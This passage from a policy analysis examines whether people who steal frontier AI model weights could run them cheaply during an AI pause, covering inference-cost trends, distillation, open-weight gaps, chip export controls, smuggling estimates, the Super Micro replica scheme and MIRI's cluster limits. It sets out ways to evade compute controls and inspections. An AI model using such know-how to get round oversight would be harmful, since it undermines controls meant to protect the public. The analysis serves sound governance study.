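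The premise holds better for some abilities than for others. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress with higher spending on inference. The share is much smaller for mathematics and software engineering, possibly because developers improved those skills through reinforcement learning, which need not make a model more expensive to run. A thief who wants the model to write malicious software may therefore be hindered less than Ord's argument suggests.

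### The falling price of a given level of ability

The cost of matching last year's model has fallen very fast, but this is different from the cost of running the newest model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

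A 13-fold annual fall in the cost of running a model offsets a 100-fold increase in inference per task after about 1.8 years. If thieves benefited from the full fall in cost, a shift of the size Ord imagines would help the backstop for less than two years.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye find that it initially falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If the decline slows steadily between these rates, the price falls 100-fold in about 1.4 years.

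Other measurements vary widely. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for the models that offered the best performance for their price. They attribute their lower figure partly to counting every token a model used, since recent reasoning models often cost less per token but write many more of them. They also left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. At their rates, offsetting a 100-fold increase would take 2 to 2.9 years.

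The hardware trend is in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index, introduced in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

The 4.6-fold figure covers all the world's chips, so it is a poor guide to what one thief can do. Dividing it by 2.6 gives about 1.8-fold more agent capacity per unit of arithmetic, which matters under a rule that counts only arithmetic, like the MIRI draft's. If an undeclared cluster improved at the same rate as the average chip, its owner could run nearly twice as many agents each year as the year before without exceeding 16 H100-equivalents.

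### How much of the fall reaches someone with fixed weights

Most people who pay 13 times less for a given score than they did a year earlier have switched to a different model. A thief who keeps using the stolen weights doesn't get that saving.

Gundlach and colleagues come closest to separating the causes. They first looked only at open-weight models, because any company can serve these and competition leaves little room for a mark-up. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. However, their definition of algorithms includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, all of which come with a newly trained model.

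On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released nine months later, scores 145. It has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and needs about a nineteenth of R1's memory and a twelfth of its arithmetic per token. The margins of error overlap, so the two models may be equally capable. Someone who had stolen R1 could not have turned its weights into those of the smaller model.

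The fall in profit margins from competition is another part of the trend that would not help a thief, because a thief with chips never pays the developer's mark-up. Prices could also stay up even as each token becomes cheaper to produce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

The table shows how long each measured trend would take to offset a 100-fold increase in inference per task.

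| Trend | Change per year | Years to offset a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given score, Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Same, two years after a model first reached the score | 4.7-fold | 3.0 |
| Price of a given score, Gundlach and colleagues | 5-fold to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Algorithmic part of that fall | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic, Epoch AI | 1.8-fold | 8 |
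| Price of computing | 1.5-fold | 11 |

The last row is inferred from Roodman and Bye's statement that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computing. If they are comparing compound rates, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Only the last two rows clearly apply to a thief whose weights stay the same, and then only if the thief can get newer chips.

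### Serving software and quantisation

The thief can also run the same weights more efficiently. Better serving software helps a great deal at first, as AMD's work on DeepSeek V4 showed, but that work began from a poor starting point. DeepSeek's own well-tuned service used about a tenth of its chips' arithmetic capacity, so software that does the same arithmetic in the same number format could improve on it about tenfold at most. Delays in reading memory and passing data between chips would keep the real improvement well below that.

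Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, saves memory, and it also saves time when a chip spends most of its time reading weights. Models generally lose very little quality at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4, and losses grow quickly below that. The loss varies by model and task, so a thief might have to test a quantised model on the intended work to measure it.

A thief can make this saving only once, because they can't keep halving the size of 4-bit weights every year without ruining the model. If the developer already uses 4-bit weights, as Moonshot does for Kimi K3, most of the saving is gone.

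Suppose, as a guess, that better software cuts the cost of a competently run stolen model to a third and that quantisation halves it again. The cost then falls six-fold, and offsetting a 100-fold increase in inference would take a further 17-fold reduction. If newer chips cut the cost 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year, this would take about five to seven years. A thief who can't get newer chips could never offset the full increase by these methods.

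### Distilling a stolen model into a smaller one

The thief could shorten those years considerably through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the stolen model's answers. When rivals distil a model through its developer's public service, the developer can limit their accounts and may hide the model's full reasoning, but neither measure hinders a thief who has the weights.

In January 2025, DeepSeek openly trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its much larger R1. In Epoch AI's data, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scores 47% on GPQA Diamond, and the R1-trained model of the same size scores 62%. DeepSeek reports 71.5% for R1. The smaller model therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap while needing a twentieth of the memory.

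It saved much less arithmetic, only about a tenth per token, because R1 uses just 37 billion of its parameters for each token while the smaller model uses all of its own. DeepSeek saved more in May 2025, when it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers of the updated R1. That model scored 61% with less than a quarter of R1's arithmetic per token. Including a saving of that size would shorten the earlier guess of five to seven years to between two and three.

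Distilled models are worse than the models they learn from, and benchmarks may understate the gap. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the models may do less well in real use than their scores suggest. A distilled model also learns best what the thief thinks to ask the original about. A thief could probably distil a cheap assistant for writing fraudulent messages, but distilling a model for difficult research might lose much of what made the stolen one worth taking.

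A thief needs little hardware to train a student model. Sixteen H100s running R1 would generate four billion tokens of worked answers in 19 days. Training a 33-billion-parameter student on those tokens once takes 6 × 33 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which the same chips could do in about a day and a half at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

Distillation can also turn the expense that Ord relies on into a one-off cost. Ord describes how DeepMind trained the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind improved a model's play by having it search through thousands of possible moves and replies, trained the model to predict the search's result without searching, and repeated the process. A thief could similarly use 100 times the usual inference on a set of mathematics or programming problems, keep the correct solutions and train a model on them. The new model would solve more such problems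 with the usual amount of inference. Ord presents this as a possible route to very fast progress for developers, who have far more chips than a thief with one small cluster.

### How far open-weight models trail

Stolen weights are valuable only as far as they outperform the open-weight models a thief could download. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

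The gap in ability averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A gap of four months can therefore be a larger difference in ability than it sounds.

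The gap is also longer for some dangerous skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. These comparisons use models that the public can test, so a thief who stole the weights of a stronger, unreleased model would get a longer lead.

In an open race, stealing a leading model gives the thief a head start of perhaps four to seven months, after which an open-weight model can do about the same. A control that delays large-scale use for that long therefore removes most of the advantage. This is a modest requirement, and chip shortages might well meet it. But the control would not stop the ability from spreading, because after seven months everyone else would have it too, including people with no wish or skill to steal a model.

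A group that only needs a capable model can also use an open-weight one instead of stealing weights. If a model a few months behind the best is good enough for fraud, controls on stolen weights do little to prevent that fraud, and the only remaining obstacle is the cost of running the open-weight model.

### How far home computers trail

Controls on data-centre chips also work only for a limited time, because small models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the leading models with open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models matched what the leading ones could do 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

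More recent scores suggest the gap was still similar in early 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 18 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it fits in the RTX 5090's 32 GB. It scored 145 on the Epoch AI index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147, so the leading models had reached that level at least ten months earlier. The estimate is rough, because Qwen's margin of error runs from 141 to 151 and compressing it to 4 bits would reduce its quality somewhat.

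In an open race, a rule that keeps thieves away from data-centre chips therefore stops them from using a given level of ability for about a year. After that, a model that anyone can run at home has roughly the same test scores as the stolen one. The rule still limits how many copies a person can run, since one gaming card can't serve thousands of agents at once.

Stolen weights do not become small enough to fit on the card. Even at 4 bits per weight, R1 needs more than ten times the card's memory. To get similar scores on a home computer, somebody has to train a new, smaller model. Epoch AI concludes that a company will find it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability. Likewise, a thief with fixed weights will find it hard to keep an advantage as long as others keep training new models.

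### Which trends a pause would stop

A pause would change this position, because it would stop most of the training that makes stolen weights obsolete. In the Epoch AI data, several of the best open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24. If the ceiling held, open-weight developers could not train another model with that much compute, and the thief's head start would last as long as the pause instead of four to seven months.

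A pause also changes Ord's accounting, which values the theft at what the thief saves by not training an equivalent model. Nobody may legally train one during a pause, so the thief gets something they couldn't legally buy. The thief must still pay for inference, but the saving on training no longer shrinks by a factor of four each year.

The ceiling alone would not preserve the gap for long. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^24 FLOP in about 16 months. How long the gap lasts therefore depends largely on whether governments can enforce the draft's restrictions on research into those methods.

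Small models are already closer to the limit. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Alibaba trained the version with 3 billion active parameters on as much text, that took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of this size falls in the draft's middle band, where runs need inspectors' approval. The home-computer trend would therefore stop only if inspectors refused such runs or approved them on the condition that developers kept the weights private.

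Distillation would be even harder to stop. Training the 33-billion-parameter model in the example on four billion tokens uses less than a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft first requires a report. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could do it in under three weeks, including the time to generate the training answers. A limit low enough to cover this would also cover much ordinary research, and inspectors would still have to find the chips.

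A pause would affect the remaining trends as follows:

| Source of lower cost | Help to a holder of fixed weights | Effect of a pause with research restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| New, more efficient models | None, unless the thief switches to them | Stops large runs; small ones need approval |
| Smaller profit margins | None | Probably little |
| Newer chips | About 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year, if the thief can get them | Slows new designs; existing designs could still replace older chips |
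| Serving software | Large for a beginner, under tenfold for an expert | Probably little while companies still serve models |
| Quantisation | At most fourfold from 16 bits to 4 | Little, because the methods are public |
| Distillation | Large savings with some loss of ability | Stops large runs only |

A pause would stop most of the 13-fold annual fall, since most of it comes from new models and competition between the companies that release them. The remaining savings, which are mainly the ones a thief can use, are smaller, and several can happen only once. A thief who starts with a 100-fold handicap could therefore need several years to overcome it rather than 1.8, which is a benefit of combining a pause with limits on chips. But a pause might be meant to last decades, and even a 1.5-fold annual improvement compounds to 58-fold over ten years.

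The thief could also use the stolen model to look for better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models when AI research by AI systems would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of inference compute. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, while if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress.

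Tadepalli estimates how many times the share of tasks and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Both numbers must be above one for progress to keep accelerating. His estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52 for the latter. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

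Someone with stolen weights and a hidden cluster would also have a fixed number of chips. In Tadepalli's model, the number of chips affects how fast research goes but not whether it eventually accelerates, so limiting chips would delay a secret research effort without ruling it out. But his model leaves out the compute needed to run experiments and train new models. Sixteen H100s would take years to train even R1, so a thief with a small cluster could think of many improvements but test few of them at full scale.

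## The record of controls on AI chips

How much a thief can do with stolen weights depends on how many chips they can get. American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether a government can keep chips from a determined buyer. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of them there. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself.

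### How the rules define a controlled chip

The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. Since October 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Chips with high performance for their silicon area need a licence at lower TPPs.

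Like the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, TPP leaves out a chip's memory, which often matters more than arithmetic for inference.

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes Nvidia's H20 as a chip designed specially to meet the American limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,370, or 15% of an H100's. But it has 96 GB of memory and reads it at 4 terabytes a second, both about a fifth more than an H100. One server with eight H20s can hold DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits per weight, while holding it on H100s takes two servers.

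The H20's slow arithmetic matters mainly when it handles many requests at once. On a dense model at 8 bits, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at a batch of about 37 requests, compared with about 300 on an H100. The H20 is therefore good at answering a few users quickly but much worse at serving many users at once or processing long prompts.

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s. Each H20 has 15% of an H100's computing power, so China imported about 1.5 million chips. Their combined memory speed equals that of about 1.8 million H100s. Counting H100-equivalents by computing power therefore understates these imports eightfold for work limited by memory speed.

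### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The limits on chip sales to China have changed often. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, and in July it lifted the restriction. China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who opposes loosening the controls, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale to China.

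A January 2026 rule let officials decide applications to sell the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This was a larger concession for inference than the H200's total processing performance (TPP) suggests, because of the chip's large, fast memory.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in its third quarter, and said in November that it was no longer shipping them. If the chips cost about $30,000 each, Nvidia sold roughly 80,000 that quarter.

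The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export office, sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also covers data centres, wherever they are, that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

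Officials disagreed about how strictly to enforce the controls. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement by the export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. McGuire, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. Any leakage during these years therefore reflects both officials' effort and the difficulty of controlling chips.

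### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The United States also briefly had a rule for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, tiered by country. It would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times the compute used to train R1. Open-weight models were exempt.

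A licensing rule like this binds the lawful owner of the weights. A developer would have needed permission to place copies in many foreign data centres, so a thief might have had fewer places to steal them from. Once the thief had a copy, the rule would have given prosecutors another charge but would not have stopped the model from running.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also removed weights from the list of controlled items. There is therefore no experience to show how well an export control on weights works.

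### How many restricted chips reached China

Chip smuggling grew within months of the October 2023 restrictions. In 2025 testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources had told him of large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. In mid-2024, The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

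Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. It is more than 30 times the 20,000 chips that could run a million copies of R1 at DeepSeek's serving rate.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle guess was that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, a rate informed by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

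For the second method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid this market. For 2024 it assumed roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The result for both years was 700,000.

The agreement between these figures gives limited reassurance, because the high end of each range is about ten times the low end and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the chips in the first count. The evidence against Megaspeed is a gap between the chips it imported, at least 136,000 from Nvidia, and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

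Other estimates are in the same range, but they partly rely on the same work. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). The stock that sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s, although the researchers call this data patchy and probably unreliable. They used a model to estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market method from the same model.

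Trade statistics provide more independent evidence on smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though these figures cover only one route.

One of the highest figures comes from SemiAnalysis, whose data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, according to a news summary (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so this would be about a million H100s, or more in H100-equivalents if many were newer chips. The figure dates from nearly a year after the period Epoch AI covered, so it may not conflict with Epoch AI's estimate.

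Smuggled chips are more expensive but still affordable. Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. At twice the price, 16 H100s would cost a thief about $1 million instead of $500,000.

Small purchases may be even harder to prevent. Epoch AI's list includes a college student who moved six of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which together can do about as much arithmetic per second as two H100s. If the chips were the 80 GB version, they could hold R1 in memory at 4 bits per weight.

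### The Super Micro case

The largest criminal case shows how smugglers got past inspectors. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that named it as the final user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

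When Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025, they saw a warehouse of thousands of non-working replicas that the defendants had set up in place of servers already sent to China. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas. Investigators later found security-camera footage of them doing this.

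That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers, but not all of them necessarily reached China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers did, over about three weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the total was between half and all of the $2.5 billion. By Epoch's conversion, $510 million of servers is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run more than a million copies of R1 at DeepSeek's rate.

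Inspectors could have caught the replicas by switching them on. They had some warning, because The Information had reported in December 2024 that smugglers were copying serial numbers onto other servers. If a pause regime registers chips, its inspectors will have to test that each one works and matches its record.

### Traces of restricted chips in published weights

In November 2026 Will DePue published a different kind of evidence, from the models themselves. Training starts from random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides up this work partly according to its number of processor cores, so the same seed can give different arrangements on different chips. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, DePue recovered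 these traces from published weights and searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for matches.

Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a licence, and there are no reports that the United States has granted one.

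The matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. In a search this large, DePue would expect the strongest coincidental match to be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The main evidence for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue reproduced the matches for V4-Flash and K3 on physical Blackwell chips.

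This is strong evidence about which chip generated the first random numbers, but weaker evidence about which chips did the rest of the training, because a company could create the starting weights on one kind of chip and train on another, though it would have little obvious reason to. Specially configured AMD chips could also produce the same pattern, but DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models may represent only five training runs.

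The analysis also can't show where the chips are or whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese company could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia, an arrangement that Epoch AI described in April 2026 as generally legal.

DePue estimates that each run used about 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months. The controls did not stop these companies from getting that many chips, but may have delayed them. The first of the six models came out in April 2026, more than a year after Nvidia started shipping Blackwells. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper.

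A pause regime could use this method to find out what hardware trained a published model. The method would not help catch a thief, because running a stolen model produces no new weights to examine.

### The world's chips and China's own

Smuggled chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI later said that 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the total, which implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

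Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the world's stock will probably be above 40 million by the end of the year. A thousand H100s, enough to run tens of thousands of agents at DeepSeek's rate, would be about one 40,000th of that stock.

Export controls can't take away the chips China makes itself, though controls on chipmaking tools and materials can limit how many it makes. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

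The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. American rules control HBM as well as finished chips. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out during 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

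Huawei has adapted its chips to this shortage. Its Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR uses slower, easily available memory and is meant for reading prompts, which needs more arithmetic and less memory speed than writing answers. The 950DT, meant for jobs such as writing answers, has 144 GB of memory and reads it at 4 terabytes a second. It has about half an H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and at least as fast.

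For inference, then, the 950DT is a more serious rival to Nvidia's chips than its TPP suggests. Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips would offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 would offer more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei's less mature software would widen the gap in practice. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, many of them with less memory than the full version.

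Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, company statements and other evidence that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds older Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The site is small for training a model to compete with leading American ones. But if its chips ran R1 as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s, relative to their arithmetic capacity, it could run about four million agents, or a million at a quarter of that efficiency.

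Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese-made chips have begun to serve popular models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek has published its inference code for Ascend chips, so a thief who had those chips would not have to write all the serving software from scratch.

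American chip controls could therefore keep a private thief in China from getting some of the best hardware, but a Chinese state agency could still run stolen weights at scale on domestic chips or on the Nvidia chips already in the country.

### What a pause could add

Export controls apply to sales, shipments and, since November, some rentals. A pause could also cover chips that people already own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about where that computing power is. The MIRI draft would require each country to find its own chips, move large clusters into declared sites and let foreign inspectors in.

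Big sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI worked out when Horinger's buildings opened partly by looking for moving cooling-tower fans in satellite images. Smaller holdings would have to be found through sales records, customs data, company accounts and informants. If the search accounted for 99% of a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, it would still miss 400,000, enough for 25,000 clusters of 16. Most of the missed chips would probably belong to people with no stolen weights, but a thief could try to buy from them.

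MIRI has also changed its definition of a cluster in a way that helps with inference. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a cluster needs registration if it has more than 16 H100s' worth of arithmetic or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is the memory of 16 H100s. The old definition counted only arithmetic, which allowed very different machines depending on the chip:

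| Chip | TPP | Memory | Unregistered chips under the arithmetic limit | With the memory limit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 96 GB | about 107 | 13 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 GB | about 31 | 8 |

MIRI made the change to stop people from training a model on many small clusters linked over the internet. In its simulations, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model as large as the leading ones this way, and makes the evader use five times as many clusters. R1 still fits easily in a single unregistered cluster under the limit, but Kimi K3, whose files take up about 1,560 GB, no longer does unless someone compresses it further.

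The rest of MIRI's argument doesn't apply to inference. MIRI expects secret training to be discovered because it would take tens of thousands of sites, where technicians might report it and network traffic could lead inspectors from one site to the next. A thief running a stolen model could use a single site, or several that don't communicate with each other.

Capping production would help more as time goes on. Nvidia's 2026 output is about as large as the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, so a regime that starts a year later may have to track down roughly twice as many chips. If 3% of Nvidia's 2026 output went unregistered, the hidden stock would grow by about 700,000 H100-equivalents. A cap would also slow thieves' access to newer chips, which are one of the few things that lower the cost of running fixed weights over time.

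Chip production is easier to monitor than chip ownership because only a few companies can make leading AI chips, and all of them need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or something similar, which is scarce. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factories and record each buyer. This would not recover chips already sold, but anyone who stole model weights would then have to get chips from that fixed stock.

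### Why slow links and inference-only chips do not help

A limit on the speed of connections between groups of chips would hinder training but not inference. Suppose two groups each train a copy of R1 and, after every step, exchange corrections to all 671 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, each group must send 1.3 terabytes, which takes about seven minutes over a 25-gigabit-per-second link. Training that needs thousands of such steps becomes very slow, although newer methods exchange data less often.

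An agent writing 21 tokens a second sends out less than 100 bytes of text a second, so even a hundred agents would barely use the slow link between groups of chips. The limit on that link could hinder inference only if each group were too small to hold the model, because the chips would then have to pass intermediate results over the link for every token. But designers make the groups large enough to hold a model so that lawful services keep working, and a stolen model would run on them just as well.

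Inference-only chips can also run stolen weights, because they run whichever weights their owner loads. A manufacturer might make such chips by leaving out the fast connections that training needs, or by supporting only number formats too coarse for training. Governments could then let people buy them with fewer checks, but chips that are better at inference are also more useful to a thief.

Relying on these measures could even weaken a backstop. If governments stopped tracking chips because the chips could not train models, anyone could openly build a large cluster for running stolen weights. The H20 is a partial precedent, because Nvidia could sell it in large numbers once it met the limits on arithmetic. To control inference, governments would have to track the number of chips and their memory, whether or not the chips could train a model, or require chips to have a built-in check for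 permission to run a model.

### When both governments want the controls to work

With export controls, one government tries to keep chips from buyers in another country whose government does not share that goal. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes, and sellers there advertise them online. Buyers have to deceive Nvidia and American officials but have little reason to hide the chips from the Chinese government.

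A pause backed by both countries would change that. China would be responsible for finding chips on its territory, including most of the smuggled ones, and it has far better access to its companies than American investigators do. Its restrictions on H20 imports in 2025 suggest it can also keep its companies from buying chips when it wants to. The smuggling estimates are therefore a poor guide to how many large clusters would stay hidden if Beijing helped look for them, and may overstate the number considerably.

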